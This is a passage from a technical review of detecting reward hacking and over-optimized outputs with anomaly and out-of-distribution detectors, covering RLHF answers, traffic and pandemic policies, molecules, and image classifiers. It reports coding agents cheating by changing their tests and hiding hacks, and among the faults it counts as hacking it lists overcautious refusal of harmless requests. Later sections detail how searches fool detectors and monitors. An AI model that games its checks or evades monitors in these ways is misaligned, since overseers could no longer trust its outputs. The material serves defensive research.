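Here r is the score, and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. p(s|x) is the distribution of the noisy summary s, and N is a standard bell curve in every dimension. The first term rewards correct predictions of people's choices. The second penalizes the summary for differing from pure noise, so information survives only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The compression should remove information such as length. People often prefer detailed answers, and an ordinary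 reward model can end up rewarding length itself.

The outlier test is the Mahalanobis test applied to these summaries:

1. Take the fine-tuned model's answers from before reinforcement learning, and compute the mean and covariance of their summaries.
2. Measure the squared Mahalanobis distance of each later answer from that mean.
3. Convert the distance to a p-value with the chi-squared distribution, and flag the answer if the p-value is below 0.01.
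4. Report the share of answers flagged, which Miao and colleagues call the Mahalanobis outlier probability.

If the test uses 128 numbers, an ordinary answer has an expected squared distance of 128, and the test flags any answer above about 168. If reinforcement learning has changed nothing, it should flag about 1% of answers. But the researchers first remove extreme cases from the ordinary answers and apply a mapping that makes hacked answers easier to distinguish, so 1% is only a rough guide.

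Across all four models and 15 datasets, answers that showed reward hacking were far from ordinary answers, while the same trained models' other answers stayed close to the ordinary ones. The share of flagged answers was low early in training and later rose sharply. The separation depended on the distance measure. In a comparison on one model and one dataset, ordinary and hacked answers overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance, and almost all answers had a cosine distance near zero.

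The most relevant results are for language models trained against an ordinary reward model, because the compressed space played no part in their training. These models drifted far from their starting point in that space, and their answers got worse late in training, according to comparisons by GPT-4.

GPT-4 also decided which answers counted as hacked. Its instructions listed three faults: severe repetition, overcautiously refusing a harmless request, and wandering off topic. A reader would notice any of these without a detector. Flattering answers and fluent answers with false claims would not have counted as hacked, so the experiments do not show whether such answers stand out.

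Miao and colleagues also conclude that the separation is specific to their compressed space. In the internal features of a standard reward model, the answers were more scattered, and outliers were not reliably hacked answers. Whether hacked answers stand out can therefore depend on which features the detector uses.

### The same distance as a training penalty

Miao and colleagues then put the distance into the training objective:

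maximize E[r(x) − γ D(x)],

where D(x) is the answer's Mahalanobis distance and γ sets the strength of the penalty. As with source critics, a low unfamiliarity score is then no longer independent evidence of good behavior, since the model might have found bad answers with ordinary summaries.

Evidence that the penalty helps therefore has to come from elsewhere, here from GPT-4's comparisons of answers. This table shows how often GPT-4 rated answers from a model trained with the penalty above those from a model trained with the same reward model but no penalty, and how often the reverse. The remaining comparisons were ties.

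| Model | Prompts testing helpfulness | Prompts testing harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2% to 24.2% | 39.2% to 16.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8% to 20.8% | 43.6% to 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5% to 19.4% | 42.0% to 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% to 28.1% | 34.8% to 19.6% |

For every model, the improvement was larger on the harmlessness prompts, which are also where some hacking remained without the penalty. This suggests that the penalty removed hacked answers rather than just making the models more cautious. But GPT-4 both labeled the hacking and judged the winners, so any fault it missed would be absent from both results.

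Miao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the penalty. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum θ·h(x) of an answer's features, and the training data narrow the weights θ down only to an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂. The lowest reward consistent with the data is then

θ̂·h(x) − √B √(h(x)ᵀ S⁻¹ h(x)),

where S describes how the features vary among ordinary answers and B sets the size of the ellipsoid. If h is measured from the ordinary average, the second square root is the Mahalanobis distance. On these assumptions, distance indicates how far the reward model could be wrong about an answer. That is more useful to an operator than strangeness in general, though it covers only errors in the weights. If the features omit something that people care about, no choice of weights can put it back.

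### Policies in traffic and pandemic simulations

An earlier benchmark evaluated whole *policies*, the rules by which a system chooses its actions. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained systems of different sizes on nine flawed proxy objectives. In five of the nine, more capable systems did worse on the true objective. One system controlled some of the cars on a highway and was supposed to shorten commutes, but its proxy objective was average speed. Small versions let their cars merge from the on-ramp, which slowed the others slightly. Larger versions stopped their cars on the ramp, which sped up highway traffic but left the people in the stopped cars stuck.

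The benchmark, Polynomaly, gives a detector one *trusted policy*, a fairly small system with acceptable results, and asks which other policies are bad. The detectors run an unknown policy and pause at regular intervals. In each situation the unknown policy has reached, they compare P, its probabilities for the possible actions, with Q, those of the trusted policy. One measure is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

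JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q).

It is zero if the two policies would act identically and highest if they would never choose the same action. A second measure, the Hellinger distance, works similarly. A detector then takes either the average or the range (the largest value minus the smallest) over the run.

None of the policies had been trained to pass these tests. The detectors' AUROCs were as follows:

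| Task and flaw in the proxy objective | Bad policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road measured | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commuting time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
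| Pandemic response, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Average Jensen-Shannon divergence tied for best on three tasks but did slightly worse than chance on the pandemic task. The bad pandemic policies imposed restrictions before any visible signs of infection. If they differed from the trusted policy mainly at those moments, averaging over 200 days would hide the difference, while taking the range would preserve it. An operator would have to know this before choosing a detector.

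The samples are too small for fine comparisons. Seven bad policies and three acceptable ones make 21 pairs, so an AUROC of 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 pairs correctly, and one pair more or less would change the result by almost five points. One of the researchers labeled the policies by their true rewards and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier.

More harmful policies did not necessarily look more unusual to the detectors. The proxy and the true objective were negatively correlated only when the proxy replaced commuting time with speed, yet the detectors based on averages could barely recognize the resulting policies. Pan and colleagues expected that such detectors would need to withstand optimization if they were used in training.

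### Coding agents

Later work on agents has mostly moved away from measuring distance to a trusted policy. One exception, a design in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), applies an isolation forest to ten statistics of a system's reward record, such as its average, its trend and the number of sudden jumps. It sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores in the training data, so about 10% of ordinary records would raise a false alarm. The statistics don't describe what the system did, so a system that cheated from the beginning and earned steady rewards could have an ordinary record.

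In most recent experiments, a language model instead judges whether a coding agent has cheated, for example by changing the tests its program has to pass. Cheating is already familiar to a language model, so these experiments do not measure unfamiliarity. They do show whether a record of the agent's work contains enough evidence to detect cheating.

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) followed Pan and colleagues in treating reward hacks as anomalies. They collected 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them harmless, and showed them to language models either singly or in groups. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single sessions and 63% on groups. The score is the average of two F1 measures, one for hacked sessions and one for harmless sessions, each of which combines missed cases and false alarms.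 A coin flip would score about 50% if the two kinds were equally common.

All the models did better when a larger share of the group was harmless, presumably because ordinary sessions gave them something to compare a hack with. That supports the idea of judging an output against normal examples. The models were good at naming mechanical tricks, such as changes to a test, but poor at naming hacks that depended on the purpose of the task, such as misuse of a tool. However, another language model had written the hacked sessions on request, with instructions to make them subtle. Hacks that arose from optimization instead might leave cruder or different traces.

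In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a language-model judge compared runs in which agents had exploited a flaw in their task with 2,352 legitimate runs. Its performance depended on how much of the record it could see:

| What the judge saw | AUROC | Hacked runs caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and actions | 96.8% | 82% |
| Actions, with mentions of hacking edited out of the reasoning | 94.7% | 62% |
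| Actions and their results only | 91.7% | 44% |

The AUROC fell by only five points from the first row to the last, but the share of hacked runs caught fell by almost half. Much of the visible evidence of hacking was in what the agents wrote about their plans, and a finished program does not include that text.

*BenchShield* (2026) reported a much worse result. A language model given an agent's task, record and outcome correctly classified only 36.4% of a small sample of hacked and honest runs. It missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The paper attributes this to the fact that the record shows what an agent tried, while the grading program's code and logs show whether the attempt affected the reward. A detector given only the record can't be reliable if the correct label depends on facts outside it.

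*HackTrace* (2026) trains a detector on a network's internal activations as the network writes code. This detector was more accurate than those applied to the finished code. It learned from labeled examples, which a one-class detector does not need, and the project released 173,561 labeled runs. The labels have to record whether the agent tried to cheat, not whether it succeeded. The test problems also have to differ from the training problems, because the detector might otherwise recognize problems on which cheating is common rather than the cheating itself.

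### Molecules and the applicability domain

Chemists have long used a check of this kind on their models. A *QSAR model* (quantitative structure-activity relationship) predicts a property of a molecule, such as toxicity, from its structure. Its *applicability domain* is the range of molecules for which the predictions should be reliable. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) describes several ways to set the limits of this range, including distance from the training molecules, the shape of their distribution and expert judgment. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* recommends sorting test molecules by their structural distance from the training set and measuring the errors in each group to see where accuracy declines.

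The first two methods are one-class checks, but they test only whether the model can reliably predict a molecule's properties. A useless or poisonous molecule can therefore fall inside the domain, and an excellent drug outside it. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* describes the same tension between novelty and reliable prediction that Fannjiang and Listgarten found in protein design.

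An unconstrained generator can propose molecules that are unstable or impossible to make. In *Impact of Applicability Domains to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Langevin, Grebner and colleagues (2023) therefore tested several definitions of the applicability domain as limits on what a generator could produce. The choice of definition had a large effect on the quality of the molecules, so an operator cannot assume that every reasonable measure of similarity will work.

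*Integrating Pharmacokinetics and Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Approaches in Generative Drug Design* made domain membership one of the goals in reinforcement learning. More than 40% of the generated molecules were inside the domains of all the relevant models, but training did not always raise that share. The paper suggests that a yes-or-no reward gave the generator too little guidance and that a continuous distance might work better. Both studies included the domain in the search, so they show how well it works as a constraint but not whether bad molecules stand out when it is left out of the search.

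A better test of that comes from *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025), which measured the domain across a library of generated molecules. A QSAR model had given 18,992 candidates a probability of more than 99% of having an odor. A separate screen looked for chemically reactive groups, which could make a molecule unsafe to inhale. The published figures imply these counts:

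| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 13,012 | 5,980 |
| Reactive candidates | 292 | 68 |
| Share that were reactive | 2.2% | 1.1% |

Reactive molecules were about twice as common inside the domain as outside it. These are over-optimized outputs, since their proxy scores are nearly perfect but their reactivity is undesirable in a perfume. Discarding everything outside the domain would have raised their share from 1.9% to 2.2%. According to the study, this is because the domain carries no information about safety.

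The domain also covered fewer molecules as their structures became more novel, so filtering by it mostly keeps the less original ones. It still included some novel molecules, since about a quarter of the candidates were inside the domain but had no close match in two reference collections that the model had not trained on.

Applicability domains are still useful for their original purpose, which is to judge when a model's predictions are reliable. Conformal methods and other uncertainty estimates work less well on molecules from a new distribution, and Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026) report in *Explicit applicability domain calculations* that a separate domain check can help show when those estimates are less reliable.

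### Machine-written text and the breadth of human writing

In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) reverse the usual check by treating machine-written text as normal and human text as the outlier. They argue that human writing varies too much in style, genre and language to form one compact group, while language models' output is much more uniform. One of their detectors therefore uses Deep SVDD to pull machine-written texts towards a center, and classifies anything far from it as human.

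On a collection with text from 27 language models, this detector had an AUROC of 98.3%, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary two-class classifier. At a 95% true-positive rate, its false-positive rate was 8.9%, compared with 75.8% for the classifier. Its AUROC was still 97.9% on unfamiliar kinds of text and 93.4% on text from unfamiliar models. Part of its training also contrasts machine text with human text, so the method is not purely one-class, and some of the gain may come from that contrast.

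The researchers also measured the average cosine distance between texts, using features from a language model. The second row covers a collection that includes machine texts altered to avoid detection, for example by paraphrasing:

| Collection | Two machine texts | Two human texts | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.30 | 0.47 | 1.60 |
| With altered texts | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

In the first row, human texts vary more than machine texts, but the two groups are far apart and a boundary around either would separate them. In the second row, a human text is on average closer to a machine text than to another human text. A boundary wide enough to accept most of the human texts could easily include the machine texts too.

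A narrow sample of human writing causes the opposite problem, since a detector may reject styles it has hardly seen. Zeng and colleagues prove that a two-class classifier can be nearly perfect on its training data and do many times worse in use. Suppose half of all texts are human, and 10% of real human writing is in styles that make up only 0.1% of the human training data. By their argument, some classifier has a loss above the minimum that is at least five times as large in use as in training, and the operator could not detect this from the training data.

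Human writing as a whole therefore has very broad support, so a conservative concept of "text that a person might write" would exclude little. A concept limited to one task, such as writing discharge notes at a single hospital, could be much narrower.

A detector of machine text also can't separate good outputs from bad ones if an AI system wrote them all, because even a perfect detector would flag every output. Miao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing a model's answers with those of an earlier version, so that any difference was more likely to be due to the optimization. The earlier version has to be trustworthy, because any fault it already had will look normal.

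Supervised detectors can learn a difference from few examples if their features suit the task. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, found that a linear boundary in a low-dimensional subspace of a language model's internal features separates human from machine text. Fewer than 100 labeled samples were enough to reach near-best performance.

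### Why the choice of features decides the result

Irrelevant features can hide even a large change. Suppose a fault moves an answer five standard deviations in one direction and leaves it ordinary in every other way. A Mahalanobis test that gives 1% false alarms on independent, normally distributed features would catch it this often:

| Number of features, including the one that changed | Chance of catching the fault |
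|---|---|
| 5 | 94% |
| 128 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 4% |

The fault is equally large in each row, but the other features add random variation that hides it. This is one reason compression could make hacked answers visible when a standard reward model's features did not. But compression can also remove the evidence, and if no remaining feature reflects the fault, the chance of flagging the answer is 1%, the same as for an ordinary answer.

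Over-optimization is therefore detectable when it changes something that the detector measures and that varies little among ordinary outputs. Repetition and needless refusals met this condition in a space built from people's preferences. Reactive groups did not meet it in the odorant study, because structural similarity to known odorants is a poor indicator of reactivity. On the pandemic task, the same policies stood out under some ways of combining the detector's measurements but not others.

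More measurements of the output are not always enough. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a model can adopt a small habit that a reward model overrates, such as a flattering tone, while hardly changing the probabilities of its outputs. It recommends monitoring the internal states of both the model and the reward model. The results from Miao and colleagues and from *HackTrace* support this, but both used human judgments or labels, which a detector trained only on ordinary examples lacks, to find the useful part of those states.

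An operator can test a set of features before relying on it, using a method suggested by Gao and colleagues' experiments on reward models. The operator chooses a task with a known true score, optimizes a proxy until the true score falls, and checks whether the detector's scores rise during the fall. If they don't, the features are unsuitable for at least that kind of failure. A rise is weaker evidence that the features are suitable, because the next proxy objective may fail in a way that changes different features.

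## Do detectors hold when the search is aimed at them?

A detector that easily catches a fault when it plays no part in the search may miss that fault once the search is rewarded for passing the detector. Pan and colleagues anticipated this danger. Most of the evidence comes from images, where searches are easy to run and anyone can see whether the result shows the class the classifier assigned.

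### Images that classifiers label with near certainty

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to find images that a classifier would label with high confidence. The algorithm kept the highest-confidence image found so far for each class. It changed one of these images at random and replaced the stored image for any class where the new one got higher confidence. Some runs changed individual pixels. Others changed a small network that turns each pixel's position into a color, which tends to produce regular patterns.

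On a classifier of handwritten digits, both versions quickly reached 99.99% confidence with images that looked nothing like digits. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, changing individual pixels gave a median confidence of only 21.6% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 classes reached 99%. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 rounds, similar to the figure for natural photographs. Most of these *fooling images* were unrecognizable.

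Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier only has to separate the classes from one another. The region it assigns to "starfish" can therefore include much of what Scheirer and colleagues call open space, which a search can easily reach.

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, found that newer classifiers have the same weakness. Their method starts with a black image, gives one color value of one pixel a random new setting, and keeps the change if the classifier's confidence in the target class rises. It makes 50,000 attempts per class. An image of this size has 150,528 color values, so the method never even tries most of them. These were the results on ImageNet:

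| Classifier | Median confidence | Classes fooled | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.9% | 89% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 96% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.6% | 100% | 3.6% |

ViT-B/16, the newest of the three classifiers, was the easiest to fool. Its median confidence passed 95% after about 13,700 attempts. All three date from 2020 or earlier, so the results do not cover 2026 image systems.

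These searches targeted classifiers, not separate detectors. But any search for high confidence automatically gets past a detector that relies on softmax confidence.

### OpenMax before and after it became the target

OpenMax rejected fooling images much better than a threshold on softmax confidence did. Bendale and Boult explain that the search that produced the images had raised one class's logit without adjusting the logits of related classes. To pass OpenMax, an image would need a plausible pattern of logits across all 1,000 classes. Bendale and Boult hoped that any image with such a pattern would also look right to people.

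Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, later tested a search aimed at OpenMax itself. They started with eight ordinary photographs, two patterned fooling images and two images of random noise. OpenMax correctly labeled the fooling and noise images "unknown". With full access to the network, they then altered each of the twelve images in small steps, trying to get OpenMax to assign it to each known class in turn.

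When the search aimed for a high logit for the target class and low logits for the rest, it succeeded for 65% to 91% of the classes, depending on the image. When it aimed for the class averages that OpenMax uses, it succeeded for 95% to 100%. The two noise images hardly changed, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.999, where 1 means identical. They had the right pattern of logits but still looked like noise, which is strong evidence against Bendale and Boult's hope.

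### Ten detectors of altered images

An *adversarial example* is an ordinary image altered, often too slightly to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten published methods for detecting such images, using handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They considered three kinds of attacker. The first knows the classifier but doesn't know about the detector. The second has full access to both. The third knows how the operator trained the detector but has neither the detector nor its exact training data.

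None of the ten methods withstood an attacker with full access. The table gives results for three of them on handwritten digits. The last column gives the average change to an image, measured as Euclidean distance. For a classifier with no detector, the average change was 2.05.

| How the detector works | Altered digits caught, attacker unaware | Success rate, attacker with full access | Average change needed |
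|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier has an extra class for altered images | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| A second network looks for altered images | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |
| Randomized copies of the classifier disagree | 75% | 98% | 3.68 |

The randomized detector held up best. On CIFAR-10, the change needed to evade it was about five times as large, though still too small for people to see.

Carlini and Wagner's first attack on this detector failed, since the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They found that their formula for combining the two goals, fooling the classifier and passing the detector, gave the search little guidance. A different formula raised the success rate to 98%. A researcher who stopped after the first attack would have concluded that the detector worked.

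Several detectors did badly on photographs even when the attacker was unaware of them. The first two methods in the table falsely flagged 40% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images when set to catch 70% of altered ones. Another method worked on digit images because their border pixels are almost always black and the attacks had lightened them slightly. An attacker could have avoided that clue by leaving the borders alone. On CIFAR-10, the method found no difference between altered and ordinary images.

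### Attacks on out-of-distribution detectors

An over-optimized output is closer to an unfamiliar image that passes as an ordinary one. If S(x) is a detector's familiarity score for image x, an attacker looks for the change δ that achieves

max S(x + δ), with no color value changing by more than ε.

A common choice for ε is 8/255, which lets each color value change by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

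Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, used this limit to attack detectors trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker had full access to each detector, and the unfamiliar images came from eight other collections. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Detector | No attack | Unfamiliar images altered | Ordinary and unfamiliar images altered |
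|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Vision transformer with OpenMax | 98.4% | 29.1% | 0.4% |
| Vision transformer with softmax confidence | 97.5% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| ALOE, a defense from 2020 | 84.3% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD, the researchers' own defense | 94.3% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The detector's AUROC was 17.2%, meaning it usually rated an altered unfamiliar image as more familiar than an ordinary image. The middle column of results is the most relevant to checking an optimizer because nobody is trying to make the human-made examples look strange.

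Methods that compare an image with stored examples are vulnerable too. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) attacked a nearest-neighbor detector by training a smooth approximation of its score and optimizing the attack against it. The detector's AUROC fell from more than 75% to about 21–34%.

### Defenses and what they cost

The usual defense is to train the detector on images altered to fool it. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) introduced ALOE, which trains on altered versions of both ordinary images and outliers. ALOE greatly improved on earlier detectors, which failed under very small changes. But its test on CIFAR-10 allowed changes of only 1/255, according to Azizmalayeri and colleagues. When they altered the unfamiliar images by up to 8/255, ALOE was barely better than chance.

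ATD also trains on altered images of both kinds. A second network generates features that resemble those of ordinary images, and the detector learns to reject them. The drawback is a lower AUROC when there is no attack, 94.3% compared with 99.5% for the best undefended detector. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ATD's AUROC was 87.7% without an attack and 73.9% with altered unfamiliar images.

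Other defenses try to create outliers close to the ordinary images, where mistakes are most likely. *RODEO* (2025) finds words related to the known labels and uses them to generate near-outliers. It reports improvements of up to 50% in AUROC under attack and competitive results without an attack. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) instead samples artificial outliers from the sparse edges of each class in the network's feature space, then trains the network so that slightly altered inputs drift back towards stable points, with separate points for ordinary and unfamiliar items. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, this raised the AUROC under attack from 37.8% to 80.1%.

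A defense from 2026 requires no retraining. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, make 25 copies of an image with random noise added and score each with an existing detector. If m is the median score and σ measures how much the scores vary, the final score is

min(c, m) + max(0, m − c) × (1 + λ/σ).

The cutoff c is the median score that 95% of ordinary images exceed, and λ sets the size of a bonus for stability. Suppose c is 0.5, λ is 0.05 and two images both have a median of 0.9. If σ is 0.05 for one and 0.5 for the other, their final scores are 1.3 and 0.94, so the stable image counts as more familiar. The bonus applies only above the cutoff, because some very unfamiliar images have stable but low scores.

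The amount of noise controls the trade-off between ordinary performance and resistance to attack. These AUROCs are for CIFAR-10 with one choice of underlying detector, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images. The attack altered the unfamiliar images by up to 8/255:

| Noise level | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
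| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

With the best underlying detector, the AUROC was 86.6% without an attack and 58.8% under attack, compared with 17.9% under attack for that detector alone. But at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, 82% of the altered unfamiliar images were still accepted.

Even these figures may be too favorable, because the main attack targeted the underlying detector instead of the complete method. Stoica and colleagues also attacked the complete method, with changes of up to 4/255, and found this less effective. But an unsuccessful attack is weak evidence of security, since Carlini and Wagner's first attempt against the randomized detector failed.

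### Certified bounds

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) explains that a weak detector can easily appear robust if the attacker starts the search from poorly chosen points or restarts it too few times. A certified bound avoids this problem because it is proven to hold for every change to the input up to a given size.

Suppose a familiarity score is 2a − 3b, where a and b are brightness values that an attacker can each change by up to 0.1. The score can then rise by at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A program can compute similar limits layer by layer for a neural network, although they usually become looser with each layer. If the upper limit on an image's score is below the threshold for acceptance, no permitted change can get the image accepted.

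An attack shows that a certain score is reachable, and a certificate sets an upper bound on reachable scores, so the detector's true performance under attack lies between the two. However, a certificate covers only small changes to particular images. A completely different image, such as one that a program has built up from a black canvas, could still score above the bound.

### Building from nothing

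Limiting attackers to small changes makes the results easy to interpret. A photograph of a truck still shows a truck after each color value has moved by 8 steps, so a detector of unfamiliar images has usually made a mistake if it accepts the photograph as one of CIFAR-100's classes. An optimizer designing a screwdriver has no such limit, so it has many more ways to pass the detector. But some of the designs that pass are good screwdrivers, and accepting those is not a mistake.

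An output that fools the detector must also score well on the optimizer's own objective. Suppose a sound screwdriver scores 70 on the proxy objective and passes the detector, while a brittle one scores 90 but is flagged. If disguising the brittleness lowers the score by 10 points, the search returns the disguised screwdriver, which scores 80. If the disguise lowers the score by 30 points, the search returns the sound one. The detector can therefore be useful even if it can be fooled, as long as fooling it lowers the score by more than the flaw raises it. A stronger search may find a disguise that lowers the score less.

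Carlini and Wagner found that some detectors make disguise harder. The randomized one nearly doubled the change needed to disguise an image of a digit. But they measured that change as a distance between images. An operator would need to know how many points of proxy score a disguise loses, which they did not measure.

Some evidence suggests that outputs that pass can be good. When Yao and colleagues added a source critic to the search, the chosen designs often improved. Some of the images from Nguyen and colleagues resembled their target classes, including a chain-link fence and a strawberry, and a selective art competition accepted a group of the evolved images. But most of the images were unrecognizable. The researchers had hoped for recognizable ones, which the same kind of pattern-generating network can produce when people choose which images to keep. Their search rewarded only high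 confidence, whether or not an image was recognizable, so the results suggest that unrecognizable images that pass are much easier to find than recognizable ones.

Detectors may be harder to fool with molecules and physical objects than with images. A program can give every pixel any color, but a molecule has to be chemically possible and a screwdriver has to be something a factory can make. Experiments on images cannot show how many ways of fooling a detector those requirements would rule out.

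### Partial remedies

Keeping the detector out of the search helps, though how much depends on the detector. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested a detector on CIFAR-10 images altered by four standard methods for fooling a classifier and got AUROCs from 88.0% to 98.2%. *TriScore* (2026) got much lower average AUROCs, 72.0% on one network and 65.9% on another, against ten attacks that targeted only the classifier.

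A search can fool a hidden detector by attacking a similar one. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, built one detector from each half and attacked the first. For the method that adds an extra class, 98% of the resulting images also fooled the second. ATD did much better in a comparable test, with an AUROC of at least 91% on unfamiliar images altered to fool seven other detectors. But ATD had trained on altered images, and the attacks in that test took only a single step. An operator who wants an independent check should therefore not build it from the same data and method as anything the optimizer can search against.

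Combining several different detectors makes the search harder but doesn't stop it. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the average confidence of three different networks. After 4,000 rounds, the median confidence was 65.2%, but the images still reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. *TriScore* combines three different signals, which were only weakly correlated on most of the tested networks. Even so, its average on one network was 72.0%, only slightly above the best rival method's 71.1%.

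Combining detectors can also raise the false-alarm rate. If five detectors each independently flag 40% of ordinary items, and any one flag is enough to reject an item, together they reject 92% (1 − 0.6⁵). Carlini and Wagner found this problem in a published method that applied a series of detectors to a network's layers. Its false-alarm rates were 92% on digits and 98% on CIFAR-10.

A limit on queries works only if it is low for the particular system and search. Gupta and colleagues repeated the earlier search that changes individual pixels, with two different budgets. The median confidence was:

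| Classifier | 8,000 queries per class | 50,000 queries per class |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 79.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 99.5% |

A limit of 8,000 queries would have protected the first two classifiers fairly well but not the third. The search received a numerical confidence after every query, which reveals more than a simple verdict. Stoica and colleagues also report that attacks without access to the detector's internals could not reliably lower its performance within the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

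Retraining a network on the images that fooled it has had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to the training data as a separate class, then searched for new ones. With handwritten digits, the search still reached 99.99% confidence, even after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable computer-generated pictures in the fooling class. It had apparently learned to reject a style of image, which would be a serious problem for an operator who wanted original designs.

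Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each classifier. For ResNet-50, this reduced the median confidence reached by the pixel-changing search from 79.5% to 2.6%. But their own method, with three times its original query budget, still reached at least 97% on all three classifiers. If the old search fails against a retrained detector, the detector may only have learned to recognize that search's style, so the operator should also test it with a longer search and a different search method.
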